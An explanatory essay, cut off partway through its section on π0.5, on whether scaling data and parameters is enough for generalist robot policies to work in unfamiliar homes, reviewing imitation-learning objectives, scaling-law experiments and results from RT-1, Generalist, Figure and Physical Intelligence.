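# Why scale is necessary but not sufficient for generalist robot models in the open world

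## What is a generalist robot model, and what would it mean for scale to be enough?

A generalist robot model is a large neural network that learns many physical tasks, often from recordings of many different robots. It either controls a robot directly or serves as a starting point for engineers building a controller. Companies and university groups build these models because they want robots that can tidy a kitchen or pack a box in buildings that nobody has prepared for them. Roboticists call such conditions the open world, where places, objects, instructions and events are not fixed in advance or fully covered by the training data.

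Language models became far more capable as developers increased their scale, meaning the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the computation used for training. Some roboticists expect the same growth to produce robots for the open world. Others think that a household robot will need scale but that scale alone won't be enough.

### How a policy runs and how it learns

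A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In a generalist robot model, the policy is a neural network that runs in a loop. Suppose a robot's instruction is to put the dishes in the sink. The network receives the instruction, images from the robot's cameras, and the position of its arms from sensors in the joints. It outputs numbers for where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should close. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again. In *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a Google project, the loop ran three times a second until the policy output a stop command or the time ran out.

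Large networks are slow, so most recent policies predict a short run of future movements, called an action chunk, at each pass. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists a model named π0 that needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card and still controls a robot at up to 50 commands a second. But the later movements in a chunk are based on old images, so if a plate slips halfway through, the policy cannot respond until the next chunk.

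Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person does the task, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), while a computer records the images and the movements. Each recording is a demonstration, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded movements well. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\right]$$

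Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations and $t$ is a moment in one of them. The observation $o_t$ holds the camera images and joint positions at that moment, and $\ell$ is the instruction in words. The chunk $a_{t:t+H}$ holds the movements the person made from then on, and $H$ sets its length. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)$ is the probability it assigns to the person's movements given the observation and the instruction. The logarithm makes the score very low when the policy assigns a recorded movement a probability near zero. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, and $\max_\theta$ means choosing the parameters that make this average as high as possible. Many current models, π0.5 among them, finish their training with a variant called flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random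 noise into a chunk over several small steps, with the person's movements still as the target.

Brohan and colleagues define the goal of RT-1 as carrying out the instruction as often as possible, but they train the network on a stand-in for that goal, the probability of recorded actions. The formula doesn't measure whether the dishes end up in the sink, so a policy that closes the gripper slightly too early may match a recording almost everywhere and still drop every plate. Small errors also grow, because each one moves the robot towards positions that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. According to Kadam and Parsa, action chunks reduce this compounding but do not eliminate it.

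Researchers therefore distinguish two measures. Action prediction error is how much the predicted movements differ from recorded ones that the model did not train on. Success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task as the testers define it. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, built a simulator for their robots partly because they found that the model's error on held-out recordings "poorly correlates with real world performance".

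### From single-task policies to vision-language-action models

For a long time, roboticists trained a separate model for every task, every robot and sometimes every room (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023, *Open X-Embodiment*). RT-1 instead used a single network of 35 million parameters to learn more than 700 instructions, though only for one type of robot. Staff recorded about 130,000 demonstrations for it over 17 months, using 13 robots in office kitchens and mock-ups of them. RT-1 succeeded on 97% of the training instructions tested, 76% of new instructions that recombined familiar verbs and objects, and 59% of tasks in unfamiliar kitchens or on unfamiliar counter surfaces.

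Roboticists first used language models as planners. In SayCan, a 2022 Google system, a language model broke a task such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and separate software moved the arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). A year later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, combined planning and control in one network. They started with a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and trained it to answer with movements. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 intervals, so that one action became a string of eight whole numbers that the network could write out like words. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

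Trained on the same robot data as RT-1, RT-2 did about twice as well on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. Its web training let it pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer, which no demonstration had covered. But Brohan and colleagues report that the web data gave RT-2 no new motions, so it could only use the movements in its robot data for new purposes.

To address the shortage of robot data, O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets into Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot. They trained models on the data from nine robot arms, then tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. A model with 55 billion parameters succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a model of the same size trained without the pooled data. When the small RT-1 network was trained on the same pooled data, its success rate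 on its original skills fell from 92% to 73%. The extra data from other robots helped Google's robot only when the network was large enough.

Since then the data has grown much faster than the networks. Kadam and Parsa count about 10,000 hours of robot recordings for π0 in 2024 and about 20,000 for LingBot-VLA in 2026, while most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. RT-2, at 55 billion, is still the largest robot policy in their survey. Speed is one likely reason newer models are smaller, since the largest RT-2 ran on cloud computers and produced one to three commands a second. VLAs also have a new rival in OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. Williams reports that in September 2026 it proved able to specify gripper positions directly, though it pauses for seconds between movements.

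A standard VLA predicts movements but not their results. *LaLa-World* (2026) points out that a person moving a cup can also picture how the cup will travel and where it will end up. Similarly, a world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. A world-action model is a single system trained to predict future images and the action chunk together, usually starting from a network that generates video. This lets the network learn about physics from every recording, including ordinary video without logged motor commands.

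Early results for world-action models are strong. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with only about 500 hours of varied robot data. Its developers report more than twice the average task progress of leading VLAs on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) cites a result on the system Fast-WAM which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from training on video, and much less from generating images of the future while the robot works. However, video models tend to be weaker at language and reasoning. How much a model learns from an hour of recorded data evidently depends on what it is trained to predict.

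### Four kinds of novelty

A robot can handle one kind of change but not another. Suppose a robot has learned to carry plates from the counter to the sink in a hundred kitchens.

A new place is a kitchen outside that hundred, where the plates look the same but the sink is somewhere else and the light is different. A new object could be a wok among the plates in a familiar kitchen, if no demonstration contained a wok. A new task could be standing the plates upright in the dishwasher rack, which takes an unfamiliar motion even though the kitchen and plates are familiar. Finally, the robot could have a new physical form, which roboticists call its embodiment. A replacement robot with longer arms and a five-fingered hand, for example, would need different commands to different joints to do the old job.

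*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts such changes by whether they alter the images, the instruction, or the movements a competent robot would have to make. This separates changes that everyday categories group together. Replacing a kitchen's white tiles with blue ones changes only the images, while raising the counter by ten centimetres also changes how the arm must move. A full pot with its lid on may look exactly like an empty one but require a different movement.

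Papers often report "zero-shot" results, meaning that the model got no further training for the new case. These results are informative only if the reader knows what was new. O'Neill and colleagues did not test new robots. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in homes absent from its training data, but on types of robot that were in it. Cui and colleagues moved a policy for picking up objects to three more robot arms without retraining and saw success rates of 70% to 83%. This shows transfer to new arms but not to a new hand, because all of the arms carried the same kind of gripper that was used to record the training data.

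### What "necessary" and "not sufficient" claim

The claim that scale is necessary means that no small-scale system has shown broad open-world ability so far. It rests on observation rather than proof, and a small-scale system that did many different chores across unfamiliar homes would refute it.

The word "broad" matters here because robots can learn narrow skills from little data. Cui and colleagues used 23 hours of demonstrations to train three separate policies for picking things up, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places, these policies succeeded on the first try in 83%, 81% and 96% of trials, respectively. On one robot arm, the picking policy succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 25% for a version of the much larger π0.5.

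That counts against the view that every useful robot skill needs thousands of hours of data. It is weaker evidence against the claim about breadth, partly because it covers only three skills. The policies also take no words as input, so someone has to mark the point the gripper should touch. When the researchers automated that step, they used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a large model from Google, so the system still relied on scale. The 23 hours were also unusually varied, with recordings from 424 environments. The RT-1 team had already concluded in 2022 that good generalisation takes "both scale and breadth".

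Black and colleagues stated early and clearly that scale is not sufficient, writing in the π0.5 paper of April 2025 that the diversity of real-world situations "requires more than just scale". Their system, trained on a mixture of very different kinds of data, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The remark can be read in at least three ways, some much stronger than others.

**No amount of scale would be enough.** To defend this reading, one would have to show that robot data lacks something necessary, however much is collected. The covered pot doesn't show this. No number of images reveals its weight before the robot lifts it, but that is a reason to add a force sensor, and a policy with one could presumably learn from more data. Experiments cannot prove this reading either, because after any failure someone can propose a larger attempt.

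The AEI Team (2026), in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, come close to it when they deny that robots can get past their present plateau by "merely scaling feedforward policy weights". Part of their argument, that VLAs act open-loop (without feedback), is overstated, since both RT-1 and π0.5 take in new images as they act. Their better point is that such policies have no explicit way to diagnose a failure and change the plan, though this is an objection to a design, which could be changed.

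**No practical amount of data would be enough.** This is the most natural reading of Black and colleagues. They grant that simple skills such as opening drawers may carry over to new places if engineers collect robot data in more of them. But for long jobs like cleaning a kitchen, they call it "infeasible" to cover the plausible scenarios by brute force. *Teach and Grow* (2026) calls the same bottleneck "physical coverage". Variations multiply, so twenty kitchen layouts, twenty kinds of dish and twenty ways of stacking them make 8,000 combinations for a single chore. Collecting data is also slow, and RT-1's 130,000 short demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months.

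This reading depends on how much it costs to collect training data, and it could stop being true if that cost falls. People can now record demonstrations with a handheld gripper and no robot, as Cui and colleagues did, and NVIDIA added 20,000 hours of first-person human video to the training data for its GR00T N1.7 model.

**Scale is not enough with today's training objective.** On this view, more demonstrations help a model match recorded movements, but that match is only loosely tied to success. RT-1's training set consisted entirely of successful episodes, so it offers little guidance on recovering from mistakes such as dropping a plate. If this reading is right, robots that also learn from their own attempts, or that predict the consequences of their movements, should get more out of the same data. This is the easiest of the three readings to test, since researchers can hold the data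 and network size fixed and change only the objective. It is also the most compatible with scaling, because someone could accept it and still expect a very large model with a better objective to succeed.

Scale would be enough if engineers could keep the robot, the network design and the training objective as they are, add only more parameters, more computation and more data of the same kinds, and see success rates rise on new places, objects, tasks and robots until a household could rely on the machine. This definition excludes new kinds of data because almost every proposed remedy reaches the network as data of some sort, and if all of it counted as scale, nobody could ever show that scale had fallen short. Some defenders of scale will object to this exclusion, and they can fairly say that web pictures and human video are also data.

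## What improves when robot models get more data and more parameters?

The clearest evidence about scale comes from experiments that keep the robot, the training method and the tests fixed, and vary only the amount of data or the size of the network. Researchers at Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai have done this for single tasks. Two companies, Generalist and Figure, have done it with far larger datasets. All of them found that more data helped, but they measured different things, and some of those measures are closer than others to whether a robot can do a job such as tidying a kitchen.

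### How a power law works

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to past results, that predicts a measure of performance from the amount of data, the number of parameters or the computation spent on training. Most scaling laws in machine learning are power laws, which have the form

$$y = \beta x^{-\alpha}$$

Here $y$ is a measure of error, such as the share of trials a robot fails, and $x$ is the amount of data. The constant $\beta$ sets the overall level of the curve, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls.

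Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations in 10 homes and fails 40% of the time in new ones. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many homes will halve its failure rate. It will fail 20% of the time after training in 40 homes, 10% after 160 and 5% after 640. The first halving takes 30 extra homes and the third takes 480. Reaching 1% would take 16,000 homes.

Under a power law, performance keeps improving, but each further gain takes more data or parameters than the last. The curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so engineers can fit it to a few small training runs and predict the result of a big one before paying for it. This only works if the line stays straight, and it won't if some failures have a cause that more data can't fix. For example, a gripper that is too weak to lift a full pot will fail however many homes the policy has learned from.

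### Environments, objects and demonstrations

Recording robot data in another home usually adds new objects and more demonstrations as well as a new place. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated these factors in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations with a handheld gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Each policy learned only one task, so the study covers new places and objects but not new tasks.

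Most of the work used two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a bottle, poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it picked up a computer mouse and set it on a mouse pad facing forward. For each task, the team recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single environment, and another 120 in each of 32 environments with a single object. They trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects or environments, using different fractions of the demonstrations.

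Testers awarded up to three points for each step of a trial, and the team rescaled the total so a perfect score was 1. To limit bias, they tested several policies side by side, chose at random which one would run next, and started them all from the same positions.

New objects were fairly easy for the policies. After training on eight bottles or eight mice, they scored above 0.8 with unseen ones, and after 32 they scored above 0.9. New environments were harder, at least when the policy had seen only a few. Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to the gap between each score and a perfect score of 1. For the mouse task, their exponents imply that each doubling of the number of objects cut the gap by about 38%, compared with 28% for each doubling of the number of environments. For pouring water, the gap shrank slightly faster with more environments than with more objects, but it started out much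 larger.

When the team trained on 16 environments with four objects in each, performance levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 demonstrations available. Once there were enough environments, adding objects to each one also helped little. With 16 environments, the pouring policy scored 0.74 with one object in each and 0.73 with four, even though the four-object version had about four times as many demonstrations.

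Lin and colleagues therefore recommend recording in as many places as possible, with a different object and about 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two more tasks, folding a towel once and unplugging a charger, using 32 places for each task. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The table gives success rates in eight unseen environments with unseen objects.

| Task | Success rate |
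|---|---|
| Pouring water | 85% |
| Placing a mouse | 92.5% |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% |
| Unplugging a charger | 90% |

These are good results for so little data, but removing the remaining failures would take far more. Lin and colleagues calculate that raising the mouse score to 0.99 would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they used. The same calculation for pouring water, using their fitted constants, gives about 3,200. These figures are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only six points, too few to tell whether the error would eventually stop falling. When the number of pairs is small, the fits also predict a gap larger than 1, which is impossible.

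Lin and colleagues also varied the size of their policy's network, which has one part that interprets the camera images and another that produces the movements. Enlarging the image part, which has to cope with unfamiliar rooms, raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. Enlarging the movement part brought no clear gain. The policy scored 0.88 with a small movement part, 0.90 with a medium one and 0.83 with a large one. The researchers suggest that a small network may already be big enough to represent the movements of one simple task, or that nobody has yet found a design for this part that scales.

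### Generalist's larger models

Larger robot models can learn more from large datasets. In November 2025 the robotics company Generalist trained models on 270,000 hours of people handling things in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Most other recent robot policies had used 20,000 hours or less. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* compares models of different sizes on a task that the company had left out of the training data. The models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

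Generalist compares the stall to ossification, a term from language model research for a network that stops absorbing new data. The finding is consistent with an earlier result from Open X-Embodiment, where pooled data made the small RT-1 network perform worse and a much larger one perform better. A small network can still be enough for less varied data, as RT-1 was for its own 700 instructions. The number of parameters a network needs seems to depend on how varied its training data is, so a developer who wants a model to handle a wider range of tasks has to increase both.

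For large enough models, Generalist reports a power law that it writes as

$$L(D) = (D_c / D)^{\alpha_D}$$

This is the curve from the example above in another notation. $D$ is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, the broad first stage of training on varied data. $L$ is the model's error on a particular task after post-training, the narrower stage that follows. $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are constants fitted for that task. The company Generalist tested 16 groups of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food, and found that more pretraining data lowered the error on all of them. It uses the curve to tell customers how much data they need to reach a given error.

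The error in this formula is action prediction error, which is an unreliable guide to success. Lin and colleagues also measured it and found that it often failed to correlate with their robots' actual performance, so they scored trials by hand. Generalist partly addresses this problem by also running blind tests on real robots, in which more pretraining data raised success rates. The gain was large when the model had only 5.6 hours of task data. But the highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from models with both full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task data.

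Five months later, that last requirement had almost disappeared. In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, which was pretrained on more than half a million hours of data, and reported an average success rate of 99% after about one hour of robot data per task. That average matches the results on the three tasks for which the company published a comparison.

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0, pretrained | GEN-1 |
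|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because Generalist compared versions of the same model with and without it. Pretraining added 68 percentage points for boxes but only 20 for phones. The results in this column of the table are hard to explain if scale is unnecessary.

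The rise from 64% to 99% is much harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computation than GEN-0, but Generalist also changed its pretraining methods and how the model runs on the robot, and added human guidance and reinforcement learning (in which a robot improves from the results of its own attempts). The company writes that it is "even more accurate to refer to GEN-1 as a system" than as a model. It doesn't report how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell how many of those 35 points came from scale.

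GEN-1's speed is one sign that the other changes contributed a lot. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. A policy trained only to reproduce those demonstrations would not be expected to be faster than they are. Generalist credits the speed partly to learning from experience and a new way of running the model, but also to pretraining on recordings of people doing other jobs quickly.

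GEN-1's tests also mostly measure repetition. The robots folded 200 boxes and packed 100 phones in a row without help. This is impressive because the pretraining data contained no robots, so the model had to learn both the job and the robot's body from a single hour of robot data. These results don't show whether it could do the same job in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Figure's thirty homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, tested its robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to its chief executive, the robots worked there "without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). They ran a model called Helix 2.5. Figure had trained it first on Index, the company's collection of videos that people record of their own chores and jobs, and then on recordings of the three chores in the test.

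Figure ran 140 trials of each chore, 420 in all, and gave no credit for partial success. A trial also failed if it took longer than one minute per toy or three minutes per towel, or if a person had to step in for safety. The counts below come from Figure's chart, as copied in Park (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index pretraining | With Index pretraining |
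|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's own text gives the overall result without pretraining as 9%, which doesn't quite match its chart.

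The homes and their sofas, beds and work surfaces were new to the robot. Figure supplied toys, towels and bedding that did not appear in the chore recordings, and used an AI model and then human reviewers to check for overlap. Staff scattered the toys and rumpled the bedding differently each time. The robot had been trained on all three chores using data from other places. According to Park, Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore and used it unchanged in all 30 homes. The test therefore covered new places and objects, but not new tasks or a new type of robot.

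Within those limits, it is one of the best-controlled experiments on the subject. Both policies had the same network design, training settings and chore recordings, and faced the same tests. Only the pretraining differed, and the success rate rose almost sevenfold. The comparison is valid even though the more successful policy still failed 44% of its trials, which rival roboticists criticized.

腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that none of these three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. That suggests that the model learned something general about handling objects, rather than just learning the chores from Index. But a small share of an enormous dataset can still be a lot of video. At the rate given in Figure's *Introducing Index*, contributors upload about 43,000 hours of video a day, and 1.90% of that would be around 800 hours. That is before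 filtering, and the true share may be smaller, but the training data could still include a great many examples of people making beds.

Figure's comparison with a network that had no pretraining shows that pretraining on Index is far better than none, but it doesn't show how much better Index is than ordinary web pretraining. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned only from Index, whereas the previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model trained on the web. Comparing these two models gives some indirect evidence. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate on a shared chore with half as much chore data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

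After showing that pretraining helps, Figure tested how much the amount of pretraining data matters. It trained four models of the same size on Index datasets with sizes in the ratio 1:2:4:8, then trained all four on the same chore data. The error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling of the Index data. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园 [GeekPark], 2026) reports that Figure used the first three results to forecast the fourth and missed by 0.54% of the full range of improvement.

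That forecast is unusually accurate, but it predicts only prediction error. Fox (2026) writes in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the model's "performance improved consistently" with more data, which is easy to misread as a claim about finished chores. The 8% and 56% come from only two points, no pretraining and full pretraining, so they can't show whether the next doubling would take the robot to 65% or to 57%. Home trials for each of the four models would have been far more useful, though slower and more costly.

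### Why more hours may not mean more coverage

Lin and colleagues found that robot models improved when their training data had better coverage, meaning that it included more of the variety a robot will meet. Thousands of extra demonstrations in the same rooms did almost nothing. These results suggest that coverage is a better first measure of a robot dataset than its size in hours, which is the figure people usually give.

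Part of the reason is that the fiftieth recording of a bottle on the same table adds little to the first forty-nine. A worse problem is shortcut learning, in which imitation learning strengthens a network's reliance on anything in its input that helps predict the recorded movements, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

A dataset might pool 10,000 demonstrations of picking up cups, all recorded at a white table in one laboratory, with 10,000 demonstrations of opening drawers, all recorded at a wooden table in another. The colour of the table is enough to identify the task, so training does little to make the network use the instruction. If the robot is then told to open a drawer at a white table, it may reach for a cup.

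Doubling the data from both laboratories would not help, because table colour would still predict the task perfectly. The developers might not notice the problem if they tested the network on held-out recordings from the same two laboratories, because its prediction error would be low. A few hundred recordings of drawers at white tables would help more than another 20,000 of the old kind, because the network could then no longer rely on table colour.

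Datasets like this are fragmented: each part has little variety and overlaps little with the others. Robot data is prone to fragmentation because a laboratory tends to record its own tasks with its own robot in its own rooms. Pooling these collections adds data and variety, but much of the variety is between collections rather than within them. The small RT-1 network's performance probably declined on pooled data for a different reason, which is that it lacked capacity. A bigger network would not necessarily avoid shortcuts, and might just learn them faster.

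Results from π0.5 are consistent with this. When Physical Intelligence, which built the model, removed recordings of stationary robots in many other homes from the training data, the model followed instructions correctly in 33% of out-of-distribution tests, down from 94%. Removing the recordings also made the dataset smaller, so this experiment separates the effects of variety and volume less cleanly than Lin and colleagues' work did.

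The companies with the most data seem to agree that raw hours are a poor measure of a dataset's value. Figure describes Index by its variety, with 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments in every 1,000 hours. Software discards any video segment that is too similar to one already accepted, then adjusts the mixture so that common chores don't crowd out rare ones. Generalist reports that "data quality and diversity matters more than sheer volume", but its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets is weak support for this, because the best and worst differ by less than 5% in prediction error and the table omits the size of each dataset.

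Volume still matters, because a dataset that covers rare situations will almost always be large. Figure's contributors would have found fewer people changing engine oil or cleaning up cat litter if they had stopped at a thousand hours. But size is a by-product of coverage here, and a developer can easily buy a large dataset that doesn't cover rare situations.

### Can a small system do without scale?

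The strongest evidence against the view that every kind of generalisation requires scale comes from Lin and colleagues. In one afternoon, four data collectors recorded 1,600 demonstrations for each task, and the resulting policies succeeded about nine times in ten in new places with new objects.

However, the policies also depended on a large collection of pictures, which Meta had used to train DINOv2, the part of the network that interprets images. When Lin and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a network of the same size that started from random numbers, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. When they kept DINOv2 but didn't adjust it to the robot data, the score was 0.00, so the policies needed both the large image collection and the small robot dataset.

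Engineers can also reduce the data a robot needs by building assumptions about the task into the system. The contact-anchored policies of Cui and colleagues needed so little data partly because they were given the point at which to touch the object. Factory automation takes this approach much further. As Generalist points out, industrial robots have been fast and reliable since the 1960s because they move precisely and their surroundings are tightly controlled. A welding arm needs no training data if every car door arrives in the same position. But each assumption rules out some situations, and most such assumptions fail in a home, where objects such as laundry baskets get moved around.

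A more serious objection to the claim that scale is necessary is that a household robot might be a library of small skills. If one skill takes four people an afternoon, a hundred would take them a hundred afternoons, which is trivial compared with the more than $1 billion that Figure has committed to data and computation over twelve months. Lin and colleagues say that planning software could use a single-task policy as a building block.

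A library of skills deserves more attention than it gets, but it has several problems. The four tasks in Lin and colleagues' study were short, with an arm working at a table. A chore made of five such steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, would succeed only 59% of the time unless the robot could notice and repair its mistakes. The robot would also need a program to choose the right skill at the right moment, given a spoken request and a messy room, and the programs that can do this today are large models trained on the web. Finally, a library contains only the skills someone thought to include. Lin and colleagues did not test new tasks because they expected that learning to handle them would require data from thousands of tasks.

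Work with the same kind of handheld device supports them so far. *RDT2* used more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations to train one model intended to follow instructions on different robots without new training for each situation. That doesn't prove a smaller dataset would have failed, since researchers with a large dataset have little reason to test how much of it they needed. A fair test of whether scale is necessary would compare a model like Helix 2.5, in unfamiliar homes, with a library of a hundred skills that each take few resources to train.

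Scale still seems necessary, but the data need not come from robots. Every system that has coped well with unfamiliar places so far has drawn on a very large and varied body of data. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task, and its pretraining data contained no robots. Helix 2.5 learned mostly from videos people filmed of themselves doing housework. Lin and colleagues relied on ordinary photographs.

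## What did a robot need besides more robot data to clean homes it had never seen?

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a VLA that could put dishes in the sink, make beds and wipe up spills in homes where nobody had recorded training data. Black and colleagues believe it was the first end-to-end learned system to clean a kitchen or bedroom in an entirely new home. The company had only about 400 hours of recordings from the kind of robot that did the cleaning, compared with the 270,000 hours of human activity that Generalist used seven months later.

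The rest of the training data came from other robots, the web, and people describing what a robot should do next. The team also retrained the model without parts of this mixture, so π0.5 is a good case for working out what each part contributed.

### Six sources of data

| Source | What it contains | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots in homes | About 400 hours of household tasks in about 100 homes | Yes | Yes |
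| Stationary robots in homes | One or two arms fixed to a surface, in a wider range of homes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory robots | Many types of robot doing many tasks, plus Open X-Embodiment | Yes | No |
| Subtask labels | Written names for the steps in robot recordings | Yes | Only for recordings from varied environments |
| Web data | Captions, questions about pictures, locations of objects | Yes | Yes |
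| Verbal instructions | People telling a working robot which step to do next | No | Yes |

The stationary arms were useful partly because they are much lighter than a robot on wheels, so staff could carry them into more homes. The laboratory recordings added tasks rather than places. Some of these tasks, such as putting dishes in a bin, were close to the chores in the tests, while others, such as grinding coffee beans, had little to do with them.

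In the first stage, 97.6% of the training examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. A single captioned photograph can count as an example, so the percentage doesn't measure how much the network learned from each source.

### The two stages of training

Black and colleagues started with an existing vision-language model, PaliGemma. In the first stage, they turned every kind of data into tokens, the small units a language model reads and writes. A caption is already text, and an object's location can be written as a few coordinates. For movements, they used FAST, which compresses an action chunk into a short string of tokens. For robots with fewer joints, they filled the unused positions with zeros so one network could learn from all the robots. Over 280,000 training steps, the network learned to predict the next token for every kind of data.

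Writing movements one token at a time is too slow for a robot that has to keep moving. In the second stage the team therefore added a smaller network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, which produces a whole chunk at once by flow matching. It started from random numbers and trained together with the main network for another 80,000 steps. The quantity that training reduces is, in simplified notation,

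$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}}$ is the error in predicting tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the action expert's error in turning noise into the recorded movements. The weight $\alpha$ was 0 in the first stage, when there was no action expert, and 10 in the second.

For the second stage, the team also dropped the laboratory recordings and limited the home recordings to successful ones below a certain length. It kept the web data to preserve what the network had learned about objects and language.

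The verbal instructions were new at this point. An expert watched the robot run the policy it had already learned and told it which step to do next, without anyone steering the arms. In one example, the policy chose to put a plate in the sink, and the expert changed this to putting it on the rack. These recordings therefore teach the network which step to choose, while the movements come from what it has already learned.

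### From a request to a movement

When π0.5 runs, it first writes down a subtask and then predicts movements for it. Black and colleagues express this by splitting one probability into two:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H},\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell}\mid o_t,\ell)$$

The symbols are those of the earlier imitation objective, with $\ell$ as the overall request and a new symbol, $\hat{\ell}$, for the subtask in words. The last term is the probability of the subtask, given the scene and the request. The term before it is the probability of the movements, given the scene and the subtask. Many earlier systems used a separate planner to choose the subtask, but here one model chooses both the subtask and the movements.

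In one of the test homes, the model was given the request "place the dishes in the sink" and images from four cameras, one on each wrist and two on the body facing forwards and backwards. It output the phrase "pick up plate", then used that phrase, the joint positions and the images from the wrist and forward cameras to produce 50 movements covering the next second. Each movement is a list of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, wheels and the lift that raises the body. Simple motor controllers carried out the movements, with no separate software to plan a path or avoid collisions.

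Once the gripper held the plate, the images changed, and the model wrote "put plate in the sink". It went on to a cup, a spoon and a bowl. It had no list of dishes, so it had to infer from the images what was left to do. The model chooses subtasks less often than it predicts movements, because picking up a plate takes longer than one chunk of movements.

The term for the movements leaves out the overall request $\ell$. This is a design choice, because the rules of probability would allow the movements to depend on the request. A large benefit is that a recording of any robot picking up any plate can help with "pick up plate", whether the original job was clearing a table or loading a bin. Web data can help with choosing the subtask even though it contains no movements.

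The choice can also lose details of a request. If someone asks for the dishes to go in the sink without being stacked, and the model writes only "put plate in the sink", the part that moves the arms never receives the instruction not to stack them. Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 handles only relatively simple requests, which they attribute to the labels in its training data.

### Tests in unfamiliar homes

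The team tested π0.5 on two types of mobile robot in three real homes that were not in its training data. For closer comparisons between versions of the model, the team used mock kitchens and bedrooms, which were also not in the training data. The four measured chores were putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed.

The scores give credit for partial success. The dishes test uses four dishes and gives one point for picking up each dish and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that puts two of the four in the sink gets 50%. Figure's later test in thirty homes would have counted that as a failure, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. The partial-credit scores also exclude some trials that the team cancelled because of robot faults, lack of time or other problems, and could therefore look somewhat better than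 what a household would experience.

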